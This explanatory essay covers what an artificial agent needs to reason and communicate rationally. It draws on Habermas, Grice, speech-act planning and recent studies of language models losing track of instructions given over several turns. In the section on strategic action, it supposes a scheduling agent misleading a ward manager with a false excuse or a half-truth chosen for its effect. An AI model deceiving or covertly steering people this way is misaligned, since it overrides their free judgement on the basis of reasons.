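# What an artificial agent needs in order to be rational in communication

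## What it means for an agent to be rational in communication

Communicative rationality is the ability and readiness to raise claims, challenge them and defend them with reasons, with the aim of reaching understanding. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026) developed the concept as a counterpart to instrumental rationality, the ability to choose the best means to given ends. Research on artificial agents has mostly used the instrumental sense. But people who deal with an agent will eventually ask it to explain its actions, and skill in choosing means is not enough by itself to let it answer.

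### Choosing a day

For example, a software agent might schedule deliveries of medical supplies in a hospital. One ward expects a delivery on Wednesday. Delivering on Thursday instead would save a trip if the ward has enough stock to last the extra day. The agent's credence that the stock is sufficient (the probability it gives to that proposition) is 0.6.

The possible outcomes differ in kind: a saved trip on one side, a ward without dressings on the other. A utility function makes them comparable. It is a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. Delivery on Wednesday scores 0. Delivery on Thursday scores 10 if the ward has enough stock and −50 if it does not. The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

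EU(Thursday) = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−50) = 6 − 20 = −14

EU(Wednesday) = 0

So the agent picks Wednesday. It thinks a delay would probably do no harm, but a shortage is five times as bad as a saved trip is good. If p is its credence that a delay would do no harm, Thursday is worth 60p − 50, so waiting is better only if p is above five sixths, or about 0.83.

Credences ought to move with the evidence, and Bayes' rule fixes by how much. The new credence in a hypothesis H, after some evidence E, equals the old credence in H times the probability of that evidence if H is true, divided by the probability of the evidence overall:

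P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Suppose the storeroom has a shelf sensor that reads "full" nine times in ten when the stock is sufficient and two times in ten when it isn't. The overall probability of a "full" reading is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.62. If the sensor reads "full", the agent's credence that the stock is sufficient rises to 0.54 / 0.62, or about 0.87. Thursday is now worth about 2.3, and the agent switches days.

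*Communication Breakdown* (Kibble, 2017), a survey of ideas of rationality in philosophy and AI, takes a ranking of agent types from a leading AI textbook. The simplest is a reflex agent, which responds to its inputs by if-then rules (if it is Wednesday, send the van). The next type also keeps an internal record of the state of the world, and the one after that acts for the sake of a goal, such as a ward that never runs out. The highest type, a utility-based agent, also compares the different ways of reaching the goal, and this scheduler would be one. The textbook counts an agent as rational if it acts to maximise the expected value of some performance measure, and the scheduler meets that standard.

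### The manager asks why

When the ward manager learns that the delivery is staying on Wednesday, she asks why. The agent could recite its calculation, but she can dispute every number in it. She can ask why it uses 0.6 when she counted the shelves this morning. She can ask who set the cost of a shortage at 50, and whether they knew that the ward next door lends supplies. She can also ask whether the scheduler should be deciding this at all.

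The expected-utility formula takes credences and utilities as inputs and has no step for asking what grounds them. The agent can use her words without such a step by treating them as further evidence, as it did with the sensor. People who say "we have enough" usually do, so its credence goes up. This is a sensible way to treat testimony, but it isn't what she wanted. Habermas (1998), in *On the Pragmatics of Communication*, holds that a speaker who asserts something wants the hearer to be convinced of it, not just to register that she believes it, and that the hearer is free to say no. The agent can also ask her why she is sure, which it cannot do with a shelf sensor.

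Habermas allows that a planner can use language to work out a course of action without addressing anyone. But once somebody questions the plan, others expect the planner to justify in public what he had considered alone, and the scheduler is in this position.

### Speech acts and the claims they carry

The vocabulary for describing such exchanges comes from a branch of philosophy that treats talk as a form of action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* uses "speech act" as a technical term for an action that someone performs by saying something, such as asserting, asking or promising, and not for every meaningful utterance. J. L. Austin distinguished the act performed in saying something (the illocutionary act) from the act of producing effects by saying it (the perlocutionary act). "The van comes on Wednesday" may be a report, a promise or a warning, depending on the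 circumstances. The meaning of the words also does not determine whether the speaker reassures or annoys the manager by saying them.

John Searle, who systematised Austin's theory, gave conditions for each type of speech act. As Kibble summarises them, a speaker who asserts something should have evidence for it, it should not be obvious that the hearer already knows it, and the assertion counts as an undertaking that it is true. A commitment is an obligation of this sort, taken on by speaking. The philosopher Robert Brandom bases his account of language on the duty to defend an assertion when challenged.

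Habermas adds an account of what the speaker vouches for. He holds that every utterance aimed at understanding makes three validity claims. Suppose the manager tells the agent, "We have enough stock, so the delivery can wait until Thursday." She vouches that the statement is true, that she sincerely believes it, and that it is appropriate, which here means that a ward manager has the authority to postpone the hospital's delivery. A listener can contest any of these claims and grant the others. He could dispute the truth of the statement by replying, "You used eleven boxes yesterday and nine are left." He could dispute her sincerity with "You only want Thursday because nobody is free to unload on Wednesday," or her authority with "Only the pharmacy can postpone this."

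The claims attach to requests as well as to statements. In Habermas's example, a professor asks a seminar participant to bring her a glass of water. He might answer that he isn't her employee, that she only wants to embarrass him in front of the others, or that the nearest tap is too far away for him to be back before the session ends. A request is neither true nor false, but this one presupposes that he can fetch the water in time. That presupposition can be false, and he would be disputing it with the last reply.

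An artificial agent needs to know which claim the other person is contesting, because each calls for a different response. More data about the shelves will not help if the manager's complaint is that nobody asked her. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas (1929—2026)*, a speaker must back a claim to truth with grounds and a claim to rightness with a justification, but must prove sincerity by being trustworthy. An agent with excellent arguments could therefore still not be believed. It could also go wrong by asking for proof of everything, since most talk rests on claims that nobody questions. Kibble repeats Brandom's remark that doubts, too, sometimes need a justification.

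Habermas argues that there are exactly three claims because a hearer can always reject an utterance in three ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* judges this argument to be question-begging. Andreas Dorschel observed that a hearer can also reject an utterance for its volume or style. Joseph Heath suspects that only the claim to truth is part of what an utterance means. If Heath is right, an agent could understand the sentence "only the pharmacy can postpone this" without knowing what justifies the rule. This would be a problem for Habermas's theory of meaning, which ties understanding a sentence to knowing what reasons would make it acceptable. It would be less of a problem for using the three claims as a list of what a person's "no" may be about, and an agent needs some such list to respond to a "no".

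### Reaching understanding and getting one's way

People coordinate by talking in two different ways. In communicative action, they make claims that each person is free to accept or reject based on the reasons given. In strategic action, one party influences the other, often through speech, for its own ends. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with a snowbound road in a small town. In one case, neighbours discuss the problem, find that they all want the road clear and agree to take turns clearing it. In the other, a wealthy recluse gets the road cleared by hinting to the mayor that a campaign donation is in doubt. The goal is the same in both cases, so one can't tell the two kinds of action apart by looking at what people want.

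In the ward example, suppose the "full" reading has made the agent favour Thursday while the manager prefers Wednesday. The agent could tell her what the sensor showed and how often it errs, and change its plan if her own count proves better. It could also tell her, falsely, that the van is out of service on Wednesday. Or it could say only true things but choose them for their likely effect on her, leaving out the sensor's error rate because it might stiffen her resistance. Habermas calls this kind of covert talk latently strategic, and identifies it by the fact that it works only as long as the speaker does not declare the aim. If the agent could announce "I am leaving out the error rate so that you will agree" and still have the same effect, it would not be acting covertly. Threats are openly strategic. A bank robber who says "Hands up!" hides nothing, but he relies on his gun rather than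 on reasons, as he would in an ordinary request.

Habermas distinguishes a weak and a strong form of communicative action. In the weak form, the manager may accept the agent's announcement "I will deliver on Wednesday" as serious because she can see that Wednesday makes sense given the agent's preferences, even if she does not share them. This form already excludes deceit. The strong form requires reasons that both sides accept as binding on them, such as a hospital rule that no ward may fall below a day's stock. On this account, an agent that can cite only its own utilities is limited to the weak form, however honest it is.

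Habermas tends to describe strategic actors as egocentric, each one calculating his own success. Several critics, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on him lists, object that one can act strategically without being selfish and can cooperate stably while doing so. The objection seems right, and the delivery case bears it out. The scheduler may care about nothing except the patients and still steer the manager with a half-truth. What makes its conduct strategic is how it obtains her agreement. (Habermas also held that strategic speech is parasitic on the communicative kind, a thesis that many of his commentators think he failed to prove.)

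### Three roots of rationality

Testing ideas against reality, learning from errors and choosing suitable means are rational capacities in their own right, alongside argument. Habermas came close to the view that real rationality lies in argument and that calculation like the scheduler's is inferior, but another German philosopher, Herbert Schnädelbach, persuaded him to give up part of it. Schnädelbach granted that people can in principle defend anything rational when someone questions it, but he denied that being rational consists in defending things. If it did, most sensible behaviour would count as irrational, since people hardly ever argue for it.

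In a 1996 essay, Habermas accepted the criticism and distinguished three roots of rationality, none of which underlies the others. Epistemic rationality belongs to knowledge. A person can rationally hold a false belief if there are good reasons for it in the circumstances, but is irrational to keep a belief while seeing that he cannot justify it. Teleological rationality belongs to purposive action and is close to what this discussion has called instrumental rationality. A decision can be rational in this sense whatever its outcome, as long as the agent chose its means deliberately and for reasons that could explain why they would normally work. Under that condition, sending the van out on Wednesday is still rational even if the ward turns out to have had plenty. Communicative rationality belongs to speech that aims at understanding. An utterance is communicatively rational when it is comprehensible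 and the speaker can credibly guarantee that she could back up its claims if somebody asked.

All three refer to justifications that someone could give. Habermas holds that argument connects the three roots, because people can use it to examine beliefs, plans and utterances alike. He calls a person rational if she can give an account of what she believes, does and says. The scheduler's credences and choices look like rudiments of epistemic and teleological rationality. But Habermas describes even the teleological root as requiring reasons that can be tested in discussion with others, and a number in the scheduler's memory is at most a candidate for such a reason.

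### Selecting, explaining and assessing

Kibble applies this scheme to artificial agents. He starts from the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez, who held that a theory of rationality serves three purposes, which are to guide the choice of actions, to explain and predict actions, and to assess them against a standard. The standard covers the choice itself and how well the agent gathered information and judged the probabilities, and some philosophers would include social norms. Bermúdez argued that decision theory, which includes expected utility, cannot serve all three purposes at once. Kibble conjectures that Habermas's three roots might together serve them all.

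| Root of rationality | Job it would serve | Question in the delivery case |
|---|---|---|
| Teleological | Selecting actions | Which day is better? |
| Epistemic | Explaining and predicting actions | Why does the manager want Thursday, and what will she do if the van comes on Wednesday? |
| Communicative | Assessing actions | Was it right to fix the day without asking her? |

Kibble proposes the match tentatively, admitting that he may be forcing the similarities. It is closest for selection and weakest for assessment, where he says only that communicative rationality could arguably be a prerequisite. He also equates communicative rationality with the ability and disposition to argue over validity claims, the sense used at the start of this discussion, whereas Habermas treats argument as what links all three roots. Kibble's version is easier to use for judging machines because one can look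 for the conduct it describes.

He then looks for it in belief-desire-intention agents, for decades a standard design in AI research. Their "beliefs" are data structures that represent parts of the world, their "desires" are preferences, and an "intention" is the course of action the agent has currently chosen. These agents don't have to talk, and when they do, designers have usually added speech as one more type of action to plan with. Philip Cohen and Raymond Perrault showed in 1979 how this could work. A planning program describes each action by the conditions it requires and the effects it has. Searle's conditions for speech acts fit that format well, so informing the manager can be a step in a plan, much like loading the van.

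The effect of informing a manager depends partly on the manager, whereas a loader controls the effect of loading a van. Cohen and Perrault avoided this problem by assuming complete cooperation, so that asking an agent to do something was enough to make it want to do it. They were more careful about informing, which in their system only made the hearer believe that the speaker believed the statement. Kibble replies that this still gives the speaker control over part of the hearer's mental state. The computer scientist Michael Wooldridge had described the difficulty as a paradox: if an agent has full control over its own mental state, nothing anyone says to it can have any effect.

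Later designs gave the hearer more autonomy. Cohen and Hector Levesque treated speech acts as attempts, which succeed if the hearer is helpful and thinks the speaker sincere. Kibble accepts their handling of autonomy but objects that the hearer has no way to query a request on specific grounds, and the speaker has no way to answer with an argument. The hearer can only accept or refuse, and after a refusal the speaker can only repeat the request or give up. FIPA's standard message language for software agents avoided much of the problem by supplying fixed protocols for common exchanges, and FIPA warned developers in its documentation that doing without them would be extremely ambitious. Munindar Singh built counterparts of Habermas's three validity claims into the definitions of his messages, but he provided no message for challenging or justifying a claim.

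Kibble concludes that belief-desire-intention agents fall short of full rationality and do not give a convincing model of communication. Part of the gap he documents is that these agents lack two moves, asking "why?" and answering "because", which a designer could add. He thinks the problem would remain, since the norms that make an utterance appropriate resist formalisation and, in his view, do not reduce to instrumental reasoning. He also wrote before language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text and usually trained further to converse and act, could supply a fluent "because" on request. The dispute continues even so, and *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that chatbots built on such models are not proper communicative agents because they adapt to users' input without reorienting themselves by norms.

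### Four capacities

If the scheduler is to hold its own with the ward manager, four capacities look like the natural things to give it.

It has to talk with humans. This includes hearing "Why Wednesday?" as a demand for a reason and working out which of its claims she is contesting. It also includes putting the reason in words she can examine. (Donald Davidson argued that without language there is no thought to give reasons for, which would make this capacity more basic than the rest.)

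To be rational in communication, an agent has to plan in response to what others say. If it is arranging a delivery with a manager and nothing she says could change the day, her right to object is meaningless. The agent's own statements must also constrain its plans. Once it has promised delivery on Wednesday, it has to make later plans that are consistent with that promise.

To communicate rationally, an agent has to model what others think. Researchers use the term "theory of mind" for the ability to attribute beliefs, aims and knowledge to others and to predict their behaviour from these. A reason only helps if it addresses the listener's doubt. If a manager doesn't know that a sensor exists, for example, citing its reading will puzzle her. To judge whether she is sincere, the agent also has to consider what she believes, as distinct from what she says.

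The agent also has to simulate possible futures and rank them by a utility function. To do this, it needs a world model, which predicts what follows from an action. Much of what the two of them have to discuss has not happened, such as what the ward would do if the dressings ran out on Wednesday night, or whether delivering half now and half on Thursday would serve everyone better. An agent that cannot work through such possibilities can say little to defend its own plan and cannot evaluate hers.

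This list is not authoritative, since the literature has no agreed inventory of what an agent needs to exchange reasons, and existing lists divide the requirements differently. Kibble ends with three capabilities, which correspond to Bermúdez's three jobs. Cohen and Levesque, thinking of software that divides up work, asked for a language in which agents can enlist help, commit themselves to tasks, report progress or failure, and refuse. Schnädelbach gave examples of rational capacities and deliberately left the list open.

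The four capacities leave out two things on Kibble's list. One is the ability to assess actions, including one's own, against a shared standard, and the other is the readiness to give way to a better argument. Simulation and planning serve to select actions, and a model of other minds serves to explain and predict them. A con artist has to talk well, adjust to what his victim says, work out what she is thinking and foresee what each move will lead to, and he may do all of this better than an honest person. It is therefore an open question whether the four capacities are enough for an agent to take part in an exchange of reasons, or only to appear to.

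## Choosing and interpreting utterances in talk with humans

Suppose the scheduler asks the ward manager whether the delivery can wait until Thursday, and she answers, "Some of the pallets can wait." Her sentence would still be true if every pallet could wait, but most listeners would conclude that at least one has to come on Wednesday, and they would feel misled if they later learned otherwise. An agent that talks with people has to draw such conclusions from what they say and expect them to do the same with what it says.

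### What listeners assume

The British philosopher Paul Grice explained these conclusions with a cooperative principle, published in 1975. People expect each other to contribute what the purpose of the conversation requires at that point. He spelled out the principle in four groups of maxims. Speakers should give as much information as the purpose requires and no more (quantity), say only what they believe and have evidence for (quality), be relevant (relation), and be clear and orderly (manner).

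The maxim of quantity explains why "Some of the pallets can wait" suggests that not all of them can. The manager could have said "all" with no more effort, and it would have been more useful to somebody planning a delivery, so she presumably doesn't believe that all of them can wait. Grice called this kind of conclusion an implicature. A speaker can cancel an implicature without contradicting herself, as in "Some of the pallets can wait. Actually, they all can."

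*In conversation with Artificial Intelligence* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2022) proposes Grice's maxims as norms for artificial agents. In one of its examples, someone who feels bad about the political situation in the Middle East asks an agent what to do, and the agent suggests doing whatever makes the person feel better. Taken literally, this permits bullying one's colleagues, but a reasonable listener will think of something like talking to a friend. To interpret the suggestion this way, the listener relies on common ground, the information that people in a conversation take for granted and assume the others take for granted too.

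Not all conversation is cooperative, as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel acknowledge, and a speaker can exploit a listener who assumes it is. The scheduler's half-truth about the shelf sensor would work this way, because the manager applies the maxim of quantity and so assumes she has heard everything relevant.

### Speech as a step in a plan

Grice described what a reasonable listener would conclude, but he gave no procedure that a computer could follow. Cohen and Perrault (1979), in *Elements of a Plan-Based Theory of Speech Acts*, supplied one for the speaker by treating speech acts as steps in a plan. A planning program looks for a sequence of actions, or operators, that leads from the present situation to a goal. In words, their operator INFORM and its companion CONVINCE look like this, where P is any proposition:

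| Operator | Preconditions | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| INFORM (speaker, hearer, P) | The speaker believes P, and wants to inform the hearer of P | The hearer believes that the speaker believes P |
| CONVINCE (speaker, hearer, P) | The hearer believes that the speaker believes P | The hearer believes P |

Suppose the scheduler wants the manager to believe that the van comes on Wednesday. It plans backwards from that goal. CONVINCE would achieve it, but only if she already believes that the scheduler believes it. INFORM would give her that second belief. INFORM requires the scheduler to believe that the van comes on Wednesday, which it does, and to want to tell her, which it does once it has adopted the plan. The preconditions are then met, so it can speak. A scheduler that knew the van was not coming could not use INFORM to say that it was, because INFORM requires the speaker to believe what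 it says.

CONVINCE stands for the manager's own step from "the scheduler believes this" to "this is true", not for a second utterance by the scheduler. Kibble points out that this step succeeds only if we assume that hearers trust speakers completely.

A hearer can use the same definitions to infer a speaker's plan from what she says. If the manager asks, "Is the van coming on Wednesday?", the scheduler can look for a plan in which her question would be a sensible step, such as finding somebody to unload the van. If it recognises that plan, it can include the hour of arrival in its answer, although she didn't ask for it.

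Cohen and Perrault wanted to characterise the speech acts a person could appropriately issue in given circumstances. Their operators determine which act to perform and what to convey, but not how to word it. A planner that has selected INFORM still has to choose between "some" and "all", and its hearer has to interpret that choice.

### A hearer who makes up her own mind

Wooldridge's paradox, that no words can affect an agent in full control of its own mind, applies even to the modest effect of INFORM. Wooldridge suggested that a speaker could at best convince such an agent that the speaker believes the statement. Kibble objects that a hearer who controls all her beliefs controls that one too. For example, the manager may suspect that the scheduler is passing on a message it has reason to doubt. Kibble argues that this makes Austin's distinction between what a speaker does in saying something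 and what the speaker brings about by saying it less useful, because the speaker may not control either result.

The paradox depends on a strong notion of control. A person can control her own beliefs and still let evidence change them. An utterance is a kind of evidence, though how far she should believe it depends on trust. Designers should still make sure that an agent that has said "the van comes on Wednesday" does not record that the manager now believes it, or even that she heard it, until she gives some sign.

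The message language for software standardised by the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA 2002) partly respects this. Each type of message has preconditions, which the sender must satisfy, and a "rational effect", which is the result the sender hopes for. The rational effect of an "inform" message is that the receiver comes to believe the proposition. The receiver only has to conclude that the sender intends this effect, and whether it adopts the belief depends on its trust in the sender. Kibble objects that trust isn't the only factor, since the receiver may have evidence of its own and a sincere, reliable sender can sometimes be wrong.

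A FIPA sender also has to choose its message according to what the receiver already thinks. Besides "inform", the course notes *ACL & Protocols* list "confirm" for a receiver who is uncertain about a true proposition and "disconfirm" for one who believes a false one. But the sender cannot directly observe what the receiver thinks.

Fixed protocols remove most of this guesswork. In FIPA's request protocol, for example, an agent that receives a request may agree or refuse, and if it agrees, it later reports success or failure. The scheduler then only needs to recognise which permitted reply has arrived and choose its next message from a short list, without a theory of what the ward's software believes.

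This works between programs whose designers have adopted the protocol, but the ward manager hasn't adopted it. If the scheduler asks her whether the delivery can wait until Thursday, she may reply, "The inspectors are coming on Thursday." She is refusing if she wants the storeroom tidy and full for them, and perhaps agreeing if she wants somebody senior there to unload. A protocol that accepts only "agree" and "refuse" can't represent her answer until the scheduler has inferred which one she means, and the protocol was meant to avoid that kind of inference.

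### Why she said "some"

In 2012 the psychologists Michael Frank and Noah Goodman put Grice's reasoning into the form of probabilities. Their model, now known as the Rational Speech Acts model, treats a listener as someone who reasons about a speaker, who in turn reasons about a simpler listener. In its usual form it has three equations, in which u is an utterance, m a possible meaning, and P(m) the listener's credence in that meaning beforehand:

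L₀(m | u) ∝ ⟦u⟧(m) × P(m)

S₁(u | m) ∝ exp(α × [log L₀(m | u) − cost(u)])

L₁(m | u) ∝ S₁(u | m) × P(m)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so one divides each set of results by its total to make the probabilities add up to 1. ⟦u⟧(m) is 1 if utterance u is true under meaning m and 0 if it is false. L₀ is a literal listener, who only discards meanings that would make the utterance false. S₁ is a speaker who prefers utterances that would lead the literal listener to the right meaning and take little effort to produce. The rationality parameter α sets how strongly she prefers them. L₁ is the pragmatic listener, who uses Bayes' rule to work back from the utterance to the meaning that the speaker probably had in mind.

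The pallets example has two possible meanings, "some but not all can wait" and "all can wait", each with a prior of 0.5. The manager can say "some" or "all", both at zero cost, and α is 1. "Some" is true under both meanings, so a literal listener who hears it still assigns 0.5 to each. "All" is true only under the second meaning, so a literal listener who hears it is certain that all can wait.

With α at 1 and no costs, the speaker picks each utterance in proportion to the probability that the literal listener would give to her meaning. If only some of the pallets can wait, "all" would be false, so she says "some" for certain. If all can wait, "some" gets weight 0.5 and "all" gets weight 1, so she says "some" with probability 0.5 / 1.5, or one third. The pragmatic listener now compares the two cases:

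L₁(some but not all | "some") = (1 × 0.5) / (1 × 0.5 + 1/3 × 0.5) = 0.75

| What the manager means | Literal listener on hearing "some" | Chance that she would say "some" | Pragmatic listener on hearing "some" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some but not all can wait | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| All can wait | 0.5 | 1/3 | 0.25 |

The implicature is a matter of degree. If the speaker chooses her words more strictly, with α at 4, the listener's credence in "some but not all" rises to about 0.94. Background knowledge can outweigh the implicature. If the scheduler had already believed with probability 0.9 that all the pallets could wait, hearing "some" would raise the probability of "some but not all" only from 0.1 to 0.19.

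The model also offers a way around the hearer-autonomy problem. The speaker chooses an utterance by predicting how a listener will interpret it, but the listener draws her own conclusion, so the speaker never sets her beliefs.

Frank and Goodman tested the idea by showing participants three objects that differed in features such as colour and shape. Participants divided an imaginary hundred dollars among the objects to bet on which one a speaker meant by a single word. The model's predictions closely matched the average bets. In a setting this small, a researcher can list every meaning and every word the speaker might have used. But a ward manager could have said "most", "the small ones" or "ask me at noon" instead of "some", and the result depends on which alternatives the listener considers. The calculation also assumes that she knows about all the pallets. If she has checked only half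 of them, the listener can infer little about the rest from "some".

The scheduler also has to consider utilities before acting on the figure of 0.75. Suppose, as before, that a saved trip is worth 10 and a shortage −50, and that postponing everything saves the trip if every pallet can wait but causes a shortage otherwise. Postponing then has an expected utility of 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × (−50) = −35, against 0 for delivering on Wednesday. But the scheduler can also ask, "Do you mean all of them?" If she says yes, it postpones and gains 10, and otherwise it delivers on Wednesday. Asking is therefore worth 0.25 × 10 = 2.5, so the scheduler should ask unless taking up her time reduces utility by more than that.

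### Conversation learned from text

Earlier conversational programs often failed to interpret even the simplest utterances. In the 2016 Loebner Prize, a chatbot competition, a judge said that a cat had got stuck climbing into a box because it was too big, and asked what was too big. Mitsuku, the most successful entrant that year, replied that at least they had tried their best and added a definition of "large". Kibble quotes the exchange to illustrate what such programs lacked.

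Language models now rarely fail in that way, though their designers didn't give them a table of speech-act operators or an equation for the listener. A model learns to predict text from writing that contains many exchanges in which one person says "some" and another asks "which ones?" A model that predicts such text well will often continue a conversation as if it had worked out the implicature. Developers then train it on examples of good assistant replies and usually apply reinforcement learning, which makes highly rated replies more likely.

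During training, the model may learn something equivalent to reasoning about a listener. Models that write out intermediate steps before answering can do such reasoning in words. But nobody has specified for the model how useful a question is in a given case, so its habits depend on its training examples and ratings. *A Survey of LLM Alignment* (2025) divides the training methods for longer conversations into the same two kinds: further examples from dialogues, and reinforcement learning adapted to dialogue.

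Training on ratings can teach a model to answer when it should first ask a question. A rater who sees one reply at a time tends to find a complete answer more helpful than a question, even when the question would have led to a better answer two turns later. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) argue in *Found in Conversation* that standard training of this kind reinforces premature answers.

### How often models ask

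People in conversation make sure they understand each other by confirming, asking what the other meant, and correcting mistakes. Linguists call this grounding. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) measured it in records of real conversations. Two of the sources, WildChat and Bing Chat, contain people talking with OpenAI's models. The third, MultiWOZ, contains pairs of people, one of whom plays the assistant. A language model labeled every turn. The researchers checked its labels against those that three of them had agreed on for ten dialogues from each source. Its F1 score averaged 0.75, where 1 is perfect, so the percentages are approximate.

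The models asked for clarification in 2% of their turns, while users asked the models for it in 6% of theirs. Shaikh and colleagues describe this as models asking for clarification a third as often as people. But the human assistants in MultiWOZ also asked for it in only 2% of their turns. The models' rate may therefore be normal for an assistant, although the researchers warn that the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison.

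Follow-up questions seek more information based on what the other person has said. Users asked 15.6 times as many of them as the models did, but only 1.7 times as many as human assistants did. The models tended to cover several possibilities at once. In 45% of their turns they gave more than the user had reasonably asked for, compared with 5% for human assistants. A scheduler with this habit would answer "some of the pallets can wait" with a separate delivery plan for every combination of pallets.

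Misunderstandings also tended to follow one another. In WildChat, 12% of conversations opened with a user turn that signalled a failure, for instance by restating an earlier request. After one such turn, the probability that the user's next turn also signalled a failure rose to 30%. Shaikh and colleagues take this as evidence that early failures make later ones more likely. But some requests are harder than others, which would produce the same pattern even if no failure caused the next.

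The researchers then built a test called RIFTS from 1,740 opening requests in WildChat. They trained a second model to predict whether a user would build on the answer, clarify something, or correct a misunderstanding, and kept requests for which the prediction was right. The correct response was a follow-up question if the user had built on the answer, a clarifying question if the user had needed to clarify or correct something, and no question otherwise. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, released in 2024 and early 2025, averaged 23% accuracy, below the 33% expected from guessing. They were right in 96% of the cases that required no question and in about 2% of the others, because they almost always answered without asking anything.

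Some of the test's classifications are debatable. It counts "What causes tailbone pain?" as a request that needs clarification, but a model could sensibly answer with the common causes. Still, almost never asking is hard to defend. Shaikh and colleagues also tried adding an instruction to ask a question whenever their predictor predicted trouble. The score of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, rose to 54%, so it was able to ask when instructed to. The improvement is less impressive than it looks, because the test's requests were selected partly by using a predictor of the same design.

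### Instructions that arrive in pieces

An agent that doesn't ask has to guess, and its guess becomes part of the conversation. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured the harm this does in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They split each of 600 instructions from existing tests into pieces, covering six kinds of task such as programming, database queries and school arithmetic. Another language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. In one example, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, then adds in separate messages that he can make 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes.

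For comparison, each of the 15 models also received the original instruction in one message and, separately, all the pieces in a single bulleted list. With the list, the models kept 95% of their original performance, so the rewording did little harm. When the same pieces arrived over several turns, performance fell by 39% on average. The researchers ran every case ten times, for more than 200,000 conversations in total, which let them separate two kinds of loss. Aptitude, the score a model reaches in its best tenth of runs, fell by 16%. Unreliability, the gap between a model's 90th and 10th percentile scores, more than doubled. Given the same instruction, a model could score about 50 points lower, out of 100, in one conversation than in another.

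Laban and colleagues found that splitting an instruction into just two parts was enough to cause the effect in both models they tested this way. The two models in the main experiment that reason at length before answering, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others. Removing the deliberate randomness from the models' choice of words did not help much either.

Laban and colleagues trace the failures partly to answers that come too early. A model receives part of the problem, assumes the rest and produces a full solution. When the missing facts arrive, it patches the old solution instead of starting again. The models also paid too much attention to the first and last turns and wrote replies that were too long. Long replies contain more assumptions, which a model can later mistake for the user's requirements. In Grice's terms, it adds things to the common ground that nobody else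 agreed to. A scheduler might guess on Monday that the heavy pallets can wait and by Tuesday treat this as the manager's wish.

Reminders recovered part of the loss. On four of the tasks, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 93 when it got the full instruction at once and 59 when it got the instruction in pieces over several turns. The score rose to 77 when a final message repeated everything the user had said, but a real assistant doesn't know which message will be the last. When the user instead repeated all earlier pieces at every turn, the score was only 65.

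These conversations are simulated, and the simulated user is in some ways easy to deal with, since she never changes her mind and eventually supplies all the facts. Laban and colleagues therefore expect larger losses in real conversations. However, the models had no instruction to wait or ask questions, and a designer who knew that requests would arrive in pieces could have added one.

Newer models do better, but they still score lower when an instruction comes in pieces than when they receive it all at once. Laban's team reran the comparison on models from GPT-5 onwards and found an average loss of 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. On Python programming, some models lost only 10 to 20%. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, repeated the comparison in September with five models. On a scale from 0 to 1,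 scores fell by 0.137 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and 0.164 for xAI's Grok 4.5, compared with 0.193 for the much older GPT-4o. Grok had the best scores when it received the full instruction at once, but Luna lost less when the instruction came in pieces, so doing a fully stated task well and finding out what the task is are evidently different skills.

Li and colleagues also tested whether a model's own earlier replies cause the harm. They took finished conversations, replaced every reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its last reply again. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, this turned 51% of the failures into successes and 15% of the successes into failures. Replacements as long as the original replies worked just as well as short ones, so the benefit did not come simply from a shorter conversation. The average gain over all tasks was small, at 0.027,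 because the effect was strongly positive where the model had to issue commands to other software but negative in programming, where an earlier draft is often worth keeping.

Li and colleagues looked more closely at 237 conversations that had gone badly and found that replacing a single earlier reply improved the outcome in 64% of them. Some of these improvements must be luck, because when they repeated 60 of the most influential replacements, only 72% had the same kind of effect in all three runs. Still, the overall results support the view that a model's earlier words can mislead it.

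### Learning to wait

If the models can solve the problems when they receive all the facts at once, their failure when the facts arrive over several turns may be a matter of habit. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that the failure comes from a misunderstanding between user and model about what the user intends, not from a lack of capability.

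The best evidence for this comes from Chen and colleagues, who trained the habit away in five small models. They first trained the models on sample conversations in which the assistant puts off answering an incomplete request. The assistant says only that it needs more information until it can tell what is missing, then asks for that particular fact. This made the models too hesitant, so in a second stage the researchers gave each model the same problem twice, once in a single message and once in pieces, and adjusted it until its final answer to the pieces resembled its answer to the whole. On school arithmetic, the trained models reached 92 to 100% of their single-message performance, in conversations up to a third shorter. With a little further training, most of the benefit carried over to database queries and software commands.

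No stronger model supplied the answers, so the ability must have been there already. But patience always helps in this test, because the simulated user eventually reveals everything. The scheduler has a van leaving on Wednesday morning, and a manager who has said all she intends to will not welcome another question.

A fairer test has to include users who have already said enough. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) introduces 423 conversations, labelled at 1,661 points for whether the user has given enough information so far to answer. In 21% of the conversations the user supplies everything early, so a model cannot succeed just by waiting until late in the conversation to answer. Eight people checked the labels in a first version and found that the lists of necessary facts systematically included some that only confirmed what anyone would have assumed. This is like making the scheduler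 wait for the manager to say that she wants the dressings dry.

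## Revising beliefs and plans on the word of others

Once the ward manager answers, the scheduler has to decide how much her answer should change its plan. It can go wrong by ignoring her or by doing whatever she says.

### From an answer to a new plan

Suppose the scheduler has no sensor reading yet. Its credence that the stock will last until Thursday is 0.6, so a Thursday delivery is worth −14 and the van is due on Wednesday. The scheduler asks the manager about the stock, and she says, "We have enough."

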